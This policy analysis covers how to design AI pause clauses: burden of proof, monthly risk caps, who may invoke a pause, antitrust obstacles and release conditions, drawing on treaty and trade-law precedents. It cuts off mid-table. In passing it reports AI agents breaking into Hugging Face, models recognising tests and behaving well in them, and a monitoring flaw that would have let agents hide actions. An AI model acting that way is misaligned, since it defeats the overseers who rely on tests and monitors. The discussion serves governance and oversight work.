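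Japan used Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement to defend restrictions on American apples, which it feared would bring in a plant disease called fire blight. It lost in 2003 because scientists had studied the disease for about 200 years and had plenty of evidence. The Appellate Body held that a country can use the article when evidence is insufficient, not merely when the science is uncertain. If an AI clause copied this wording, a developer with a thousand inconclusive test results could argue that the clause didn't apply because there was plenty of evidence. An AI clause should therefore cover evidence that is "insufficient or inconclusive".

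In a case about Japan's rules for testing fruit varieties, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the "reasonable period" for reviewing a provisional measure depends partly on how difficult the missing information is to obtain. Japan lost because it could have collected the information fairly easily. Evidence that a powerful AI system is safe might take decades to obtain, so by the same reasoning a provisional pause could lawfully last that long.

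Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will. To rebut the presumption, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

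The Commission therefore starts with a number that it can check, and the developer, which knows the model best, has to explain why the number is misleading. The consequences are also fairly mild. A developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop. A false alarm does much less harm than it would if it triggered a pause, so the EU can use a crude indicator.

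A presumption in a pause clause would need a stricter rule about rebuttal. In the example, suppose a positive result creates a presumption of danger, and the developer answers with a negative result from a second, independent test of the same quality. The risk falls from 30 per cent to 8.6 per cent, which is still higher than before any testing, because a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by eight while a negative result divides them by only 4.5. The developer would need three negative results after the positive one to bring the risk below 1 per cent. A clause that let one negative result cancel a positive one would leave the parties with more risk than they probably realised.

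### Making developers show safety

Drug developers must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and some AI companies now describe a similar duty for themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose unacceptable risk.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, a developer should remove training tasks that reward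 cheating, let its strongest models attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and keep records that an agent cannot alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI both carries the burden of proof and judges whether that burden has been met.

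OpenAI applies the burden of proof most clearly on a much smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's monitoring system sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is practical because it affects only one activity, although the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the compute used for the monitored inference.

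The proposed ban on superintelligence would also put the burden of proof on developers, across the whole industry. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement that more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition that would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how to measure consensus or public support.

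Scientists are far from such a consensus. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would put the statement into practice, cite this survey and think the halt could last for decades.

Critics of this burden can argue that nobody can prove a system smarter than its examiners is safe, so a pause that depends on proof will be permanent. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI's growing complexity makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies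 may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. She thinks it is hard to confidently limit the risk even for a few months ahead.

The worked example supports the critics up to a point. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous models, or 1 per cent of all models, recognise every test and behave well in it. Even if the parties tested forever, caught every other dangerous model and cleared every false alarm, 1 in 96 of the models that passed, or 1.04 per cent, would still be dangerous. A developer that had to show a risk below 1 per cent could never do so by testing, however safe its model was.

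Supporters of placing the burden on developers can answer that the standard need not require certainty. The parties could accept a 2 per cent risk if they thought a longer pause would be worse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties a safety case to "a given context", so a developer can ask for permission to do something narrow, such as training a model without internet access, without showing that the model would be safe everywhere.

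A developer can also rely on evidence besides tests. If containment would stop nine out of ten dangerous models from doing harm, a negative result leaves a 0.12 per cent chance of a model that is both dangerous and able to escape. But the most capable models are also the best at escaping, as Hugging Face found, so containment would probably work worst when it matters most. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes an OpenAI article that recommends combining fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. A model that recognises one of these may not recognise the others.

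Splitting a safety argument into parts makes it easier to check. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about subversion (a model covertly working against its developer) that the outside evaluator Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: training did not encourage it, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it while employees were using them, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. A clean record during internal use means little unless the monitors could have detected subversion, so a clause should specify which claims the developer must establish together.

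Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can accept that the pause may be permanent. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry, but they consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction worse. Existing AI would also remain available, and the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could still help to solve pressing problems. These arguments are reasonable for a ban on systems far beyond human ability, but weak for a clause that would stop every new model, because most new models would probably be harmless.

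### Making regulators show danger

Under the opposite rule, a developer may continue until someone else shows that its model is too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty along these lines. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, but an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development only if it judged the risks unacceptable.

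Amodei's outline for a US law puts the burden of proof on the government in some cases and on companies in others. According to Common Dreams, the government would need a finding from independent tests to block a model, while companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. The waiting period he proposes would apply without any finding.

This burden protects developers from arbitrary decisions. If doubt were enough to trigger the clause, a government could use it against a company it disliked, and a rival country could keep raising doubts to keep a competitor paused. Developers of harmless models also don't have to wait for a proof of safety that may never come.

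But the regulator has to rely on evidence the developer holds. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme announced in November fell short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

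Apollo can still publish critical findings, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said, Apollo can report the refusal, which is useful to readers. A regulator that had the same access but had to prove danger might lose its case simply because the company declined to confirm the evidence.

The clause could shift the loss back to the developer in such cases through what judges call an adverse inference. If a party withholds evidence that it controls, the judge may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. The regulator would still have to establish danger, but a test that the developer refused would count as a positive result. Developers would then have to choose between giving access and accepting the presumption.

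Another reply is to lower the standard of evidence but leave the burden of proof with the regulator. In the example, a regulator that had to show a 50 per cent risk could never stop a model on the basis of one test, but one that had to show a 20 per cent risk could stop every model with a positive result. Much of the complaint that regulators could never act in time is about the high standard. Lowering it would not address the rest of the complaint, that danger may remain hidden from everyone until it is too late, because a model without a positive result would still go ahead.

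### A cap on monthly risk

Under the AI Futures Project's cap on risk, for example 1 per cent a month, outside assessors would base their estimates on the companies' safety cases. A company that could not explain how it would control its next model would presumably receive a higher estimate. This puts much of the burden of proof on the developer but does not require it to prove safety.

The 1 per cent figure comes from an example, and the project stresses that it is highly uncertain about the inputs. It assumes that three companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent at that speed, and at around 40 per cent with good regulation that still kept the US ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for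 18 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 per cent, which is close to the 40 per cent target.

The calculation depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If regulation stretched it from 18 months to 30, each company would have to stay below about 0.57 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent. A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total risk unless the number of months is also limited, and a cap per company does not limit it if new companies can join. The project would allow more risk in later months than in earlier ones, but it does not propose a schedule.

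The cap also reflects what the US could achieve on its own, which may be more risk than anyone should accept. It would let three companies together run a risk of 11 per cent in four months, more than the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The project calls its own threshold "enormously high", noting that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Existential Risk Observatory mentions the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor years. Engineers can work towards those figures from the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover.

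A cap must also define the event it limits. In the worked example, "1 per cent" was the chance that a model was dangerous, whereas the cap limits the chance of a takeover within a month. If a dangerous model had, say, a one in five chance of causing a takeover in any month, an untested model would be exactly at the cap, with a risk of 1 per cent. A negative test result would lower this risk to 0.23 per cent, and a positive result would raise it to 5.9 per cent. Whether the company could continue would then depend on the result, which made no difference under the rule that the model itself must be 99 per cent likely to be safe.

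Cotra's criticism is most damaging here, because a cap needs a numerical estimate and she doubts that anyone can produce one. The project concedes that METR's existing assessments of companies contain no such estimates. It also expects companies to press assessors for low numbers, and worries that a badly run cap could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. Biased judgment is hard to prove, and would be harder to expose than a bribe to overlook a breach of a compute limit.

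Its main reply is that the cap rewards companies for reducing risk. A company could lower its risk estimate by choosing a safer but less efficient training method, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving, and could then move faster when the evidence was good. A limit on computing power would treat careful and careless companies alike. Publishing the assessors' evidence, as Cotra urges for claims about risk in general, would also let outsiders see why two estimates differed, even if they could not tell which was right.

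Between rival countries, the cap's effect would depend heavily on how the parties combined their risk estimates. The project suggests a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. Suppose American assessors put a Chinese developer's risk at 3 per cent a month and Chinese assessors put it at 0.2 per cent. With equal weights, the average would be 1.6 per cent and the developer would have to cut its risk. If the Chinese assessors had three-quarters of the weight, the average would be 0.9 per cent and the developer could carry on.

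## Deciding who may invoke the clause

Whoever set the weights in such an average would hold much of the power to stop a company, and every trigger clause gives that power to somebody. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company also accepted that no institution yet has the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

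The options range from a clause that takes effect automatically, which leaves nobody any discretion, to one that a company applies to itself. In between, the parties can leave the decision to independent experts, put it to a vote, or let any one party act alone. Drafters comparing these options should ask who sees the evidence, who can block a decision, and who gains from a delay.

### Automatic effect

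The United States has tried a nearly automatic clause for nuclear tests. Under the Glenn Amendment, which Congress strengthened in 1994, if a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers explodes a nuclear device, the president must cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to it. The president could delay the penalty briefly but not cancel it. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. He also imposed them on Pakistan after it tested two weeks later.

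Nobody could block the sanctions at the start, but the people who bore the cost soon appealed to Congress. By July, Congress had exempted credit for farm exports because American wheat growers stood to lose sales to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year. An AI clause that left no room for judgment would probably face the same pressure, and the parties to a treaty could not amend the clause in two months.

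Even an automatic clause needs somebody to establish that its condition has been met. That was easy in 1998, since India announced its own nuclear tests. A developer does not announce how much computing power a training run has used, so a clause that takes effect at 10^24 FLOP gives some discretion to whoever keeps the records. The developer sees the number first and gains from reporting it late. The parties could remove much of that gain by making the duty start when the run passes the threshold, so that any training after that point would be a breach no matter when the developer reported it.

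### Experts and officials

Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of outside experts. This is the WHO's highest alarm. The affected country gives its view but has no veto. If the country and the director-general cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general consults the committee and then decides.

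The emergency committee's advice does not bind the director-general of the World Health Organization. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared monkeypox an emergency although nine committee members opposed a declaration and six supported it. During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, he followed the committee's advice against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. He declared an emergency that July, when more than 1,600 people had died.

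In June 2019 the experts worried that a declaration might lead other countries to close borders and restrict trade, which would have hurt the response. They were therefore weighing the consequences of a declaration as well as whether the outbreak met the definition. An AI clause could separate these questions by fixing the consequence in its text and leaving experts to judge only whether a model has met the condition.

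Governments can accept one person having so much discretion because the recommendations that follow a declaration do not bind them. They would be much less likely to let one official decide whether their leading AI company must stop work. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty gives that power to a network of government AI safety institutes, and how the network votes would matter as much as how well each institute tests AI systems.

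Suppose five institutes examine a model separately. Each catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The last column shows what happens if one of the five always votes to pause, because it wants to slow a rival, and another never does, because the developer is its country's national champion.

| Votes needed to pause | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | With the two biased institutes |
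|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 41% | Every model stops |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% | 90% of dangerous and 3% of safe models stop |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | No model ever stops |

A majority rule does well because the biased votes cancel out and the three honest institutes decide. If a single vote is enough, the hostile institute can invoke the clause alone, and if the vote must be unanimous, the protective institute can block it.

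The figures are valid only if the institutes make independent mistakes. If all five read the same file from the developer, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, and a vote among them will be little better than one institute's opinion. The network that governments founded in November 2024 had ten members and did not include China, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to give it evidence.

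Under the European Union's AI Act, independent experts can raise an alert, but the European Commission decides whether to act. Article 90 allows a scientific panel to send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce it. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

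The Commission can see more evidence than anyone else outside the company, but it also has wide discretion. The articles use "may" at almost every step, and neither sets a deadline for acting on an alert. During a "structured dialogue", the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Delay favours the developer, since its model stays on sale in the meantime. The power to restrict or recall covers models on the market, so it does little about a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research.

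A pause clause could use the same institutions with a different default. For example, an alert from the panel could suspend a training run after ten days unless the Commission rejected the alert and published its reasons. The Commission could still overrule the panel, but it could no longer block a suspension by doing nothing.

### Votes, and what happens without one

Treaties on weapons show how much the default matters. Each of the procedures below starts with a complaint from a single state.

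| Procedure | If the vote fails | Votes needed to change that | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection goes ahead | Three quarters of a 41-member council, so 31, to stop it | 12 hours |
| On-site inspection, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No inspection | 30 of 51 council members to approve it | 96 hours |
| Snapback of UN sanctions, Iran nuclear deal | Sanctions return | 9 of 15 Security Council members, with no veto, to keep them lifted | 30 days |

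If 20 members of a 51-member council want an inspection, 20 oppose it and 11 abstain, the request fails under the test-ban rule because it is ten votes short. Under the chemical weapons rule the inspection goes ahead, because opponents would need three quarters of the council, or 39 votes, to block it. A government that wants to offend nobody will abstain under either rule, but its abstention has the same effect as a vote against inspection under the test-ban rule and a vote for it under the chemical weapons rule.

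The chemical weapons council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule is untested. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force.

The test-ban negotiators also changed the default partway through an inspection. Once the council approves an inspection, the inspectors must report progress within 25 days, and they may then continue unless a majority of the whole council votes to stop them. Drilling for samples needs a new majority in favour. Negotiators can evidently choose a different default for each step, depending on how intrusive it is. In an AI agreement, inspectors might get a company's training logs unless a large majority objected, while a halt to training might need a majority in support.

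The two treaties also differ in who sees the evidence. A state that requests a nuclear inspection can rely on its own intelligence or on a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, whose data all parties can examine. A state that accuses another under the chemical weapons treaty usually has only its own information, which it may not want to reveal. An AI council would probably be closer to the chemical case. It might see satellite images of a data centre, but only the company and perhaps a foreign intelligence agency would know what happened inside.

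Evidence can also disappear faster in an AI case than in a chemical weapons case. In a chemical weapons case, the accused state may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime, which works for drums of chemicals, but a company can delete a log or send a copy of a model abroad in much less time, without anyone leaving the building. An AI agreement should therefore require the accused to preserve its records from the moment of the complaint, before the council votes.

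The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as its first members. They argue that having fewer parties makes the agreement faster to change. With two members, nearly everything depends on what happens when they disagree. The draft requires both to approve monitored training runs, so either can stop the other's. If both had to approve a halt instead, no halt would pass, because the accused country would have to vote against itself.

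The council could later admit other states with significant influence over AI, but decisions would become much harder if each new member had a veto. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, two members would pass 81 per cent of proposals, five would pass 59 per cent and ten would pass 35 per cent. States left outside the council, however, would have to accept decisions based on evidence that the two leading powers had gathered about each other.

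The American and Chinese vetoes over changes to the compute limits raise a similar difficulty. Better algorithms make a fixed limit less restrictive every year, so a country that wants to develop AI faster benefits from vetoing any revision. The parties could reverse this incentive by letting the limits fall on a schedule unless both countries voted to hold them. Both would then have a reason to renegotiate whenever the schedule proved wrong.

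### A single party with a reversed vote

The Iran deal went further by letting one government begin a process that its opponents could not stop. Under Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, any participant in the deal could notify the council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

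Russia and China can normally veto new sanctions on a partner. Here the council had to vote to continue the relief, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back with a veto. Western governments had obtained this power in exchange for lifting the sanctions.

The first attempt to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed because the parties disagreed about who could invoke the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, arguing that it was still a participant because the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal listed it as one. Thirteen of the council's 15 members disagreed, the council took no action on the request, and most countries continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. A clause that any "party" may invoke should specify whether a state that has left the agreement, or has broken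 its own duties under it, still counts as a party.

Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had built up more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far beyond the deal's limits. The three governments offered to delay restoring sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October, so they had little time to bargain and Iran had a reason to stall.

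On 19 September the council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported the resolution, nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months received the same four votes. The sanctions came back on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the European governments had lost the right to use the clause by breaking their own promises under the deal and skipping steps in its dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were well documented. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution and all its provisions had expired. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the sanctions are legally in force.

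The reversed vote guaranteed a decision but could not make the losers accept it. That may be enough for sanctions, since the governments that support them can apply them anyway. The same split would do more damage to a joint pause, which depends on the losing side stopping. If the parties agreed beforehand on a neutral body to settle who may invoke the clause and whether the notice is valid, the losers would at least have fewer arguments against the decision.

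### Judging one's own case

A self-judging clause gives a party the most freedom short of withdrawing from the agreement. The best-known example is the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. It lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations".

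For decades nobody had an authoritative answer on how far that freedom went. Then Ukraine complained to the WTO about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security, so the panel had no power to decide the case. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the exception was self-judging.

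The panel rejected that reading in April 2019. It held that the words "which it considers" let a country decide whether an action is necessary, but that judges can examine whether a war or emergency exists. The country must also act in good faith, which means explaining its security interests and choosing a measure with some plausible connection to them. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and that Russia met the other conditions, so Russia won the case.

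The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. It had defended its tariffs on steel and aluminium as a security measure, but WTO panels found no emergency that would justify them. It said the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed. The United States had blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had therefore been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the appeal left the rulings without legal effect.

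Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling by withholding its consent. Since then, a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Although that is about as strong a default as a treaty can have, one member defeated it by keeping the judges' seats empty. An AI agreement that relies on an expert panel should let members stay until their replacements arrive, or let somebody outside the dispute fill vacancies.

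The Russian case offers a sensible model for an escape clause in a pause agreement. Suppose the clause lets a country resume training if a rival has secretly continued. If the country may do whatever it "considers necessary" once it "considers" that the rival has cheated, suspicion alone will be enough to end the pause. A better clause would require an outside body to confirm a fact, such as an undeclared data centre or a refused inspection, and let the country judge what response it needs. Governments are unlikely to accept much less freedom than that on a matter of security.

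### The company and the outsiders it admits

Companies have even more discretion under their own policies. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, it "would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice in time, or why he would then stop. The company sees all the evidence, nobody else can overrule it, and it earns money while it decides.

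Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a version of this wait for itself, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI business, notes that it lasts only 14 days. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The shorter wait is understandable, because a company that waits longer than its rivals loses ground to them, but that pressure is also a good reason to let somebody else set the length. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

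Amodei's main remedy is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading company give a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He called this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. His November sequel would legally require every frontier company to give evaluators this access.

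The evaluators have since received very different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the arrangement at Anthropic, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a summer trial at OpenAI. thezvi's account describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
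|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools; Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them | Anthropic cannot block reports and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories; METR may describe and criticise them |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, escorted, using devices that stayed on the premises | A broad summary of a 61-page report; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
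| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and the documents behind its safety cases | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

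Even in the narrow summer trial, METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

The November agreements leave out the first job on Amodei's list. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI says the industry has not yet standardised the rules for such work. According to CNA, companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is reasonable when one organisation works inside several competitors.

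Anthropic offers better terms, but only to METR. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should assess it. The conflict of interest exists whether Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says, or each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety, as Tom's Guide reports.

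A more basic limit is that an embedded evaluator can see the evidence but cannot invoke the clause. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that an AI company has broken a promise can publish a report and hope that customers, employees or politicians react. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, so its concerns conflict with its commercial interests.

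Amodei's sequel would give regulators the power to block models, which partly meets this objection. A clause could connect the two roles by requiring the regulator to decide within a fixed time after an evaluator issues a written finding. The evaluator could not stop the company, but neither the company nor the regulator could withhold or ignore the evidence. Evaluators would also need protection from dismissal by the company, which would otherwise have some control over when a finding appeared.

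### Companies pausing together

A company that stops alone gives up its lead to a rival, so companies have reason to agree on a shared trigger. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes such a scheme. Testers examine the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Developers resume once they have analysed the capability and met certain safety thresholds.

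Much of the discretion lies in deciding when a model "fails" and which other models are "similar", since the scheme leaves both words open. Its authors want a high threshold for failure that still catches every dangerous model, which they admit is hard to set. A narrow reading of "similar" would stop one company and a broad one would stop the whole industry, so whoever interprets the word after a failure will decide which competitors have to stop.

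Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares the legal risks of pausing under them.

| Version | Who invokes the pause | How a developer could escape it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Ignore the pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | The developers, on agreed conditions | Break the agreement or dispute the test | High |
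| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | Withhold a model or end the contract | Lower than for a collective agreement, but real |
| Legal duty | The developer, because the law requires it | Break the law or challenge it in court | Small |

The auditor version handles access to evidence best. One organisation would know every member's results and have a contractual right to warn the others, so a developer could not hide a failed test. No developer would have to show its model to a competitor. But a company that expected a bad result could refuse to renew its contract, and the contracts would not bind companies that had never signed one.

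American antitrust law is an obstacle to the collective versions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under what is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell their products for a while.

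Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work would also prove the case against it. Notifying rivals, verifying that they have stopped and punishing those who carry on all show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A voluntary pause avoids this problem only because nobody has promised anything, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 professional engineers defended their rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their case differs because their products might harm millions of people who never bought them. A court might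 be receptive, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to test the argument.

Customers who lost access to a better model could sue for three times their losses, others could follow with class actions, and state attorneys general could bring their own cases. A federal promise not to prosecute would not stop any of these lawsuits, so the form of a waiver matters. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing laws such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It suggests that companies would be safer if they funded safety research together and each set its own development timetable. That advice is sound for avoiding lawsuits, but it removes the joint trigger.

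In his September essay, Amodei asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as a request for permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on their pace. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of measures each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but not necessarily of a trigger that binds rivals.

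*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative expects pacing to create a cartel that protects Anthropic and other large firms from newcomers. If the leading companies may invoke the clause, they can make everyone pause when a smaller rival is about to catch up. Felstead shares some of the critics' suspicion and wants a narrow exception with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

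Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a possible model. It gives companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Nobody has tested whether a pause in AI development would qualify. The American defence would not protect the companies in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows exemptions.

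Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. This is Alaga and Schuett's version with a legal duty. He sees no sign that Congress is about to adopt such a statute. It would also mean that companies no longer decide when to invoke the clause, so the firms asking for a waiver would have to accept a decision-maker they did not choose.

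## Fixing how long a pause lasts, what ends it, and what happens if a rival continues

A government deciding whether to join a pause will want to know how it can get out. In a paper presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke looked at how arms control and environmental treaties end. He found none that said what goal, once met, would end the treaty. The drafters mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. An AI pause needs rules for both situations, because most people who propose one expect development to resume eventually.

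### Seven conditions for ending a pause

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and that they will end the pause by raising the cap in steps. He also assumes that no party can remotely switch off another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

He grades the possible release conditions on accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. The first two mean much the same as they do for any other trigger. Preservation of sovereignty is how easily a state can get out if its view of AI changes, which matters because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

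| Condition | How the pause ends | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
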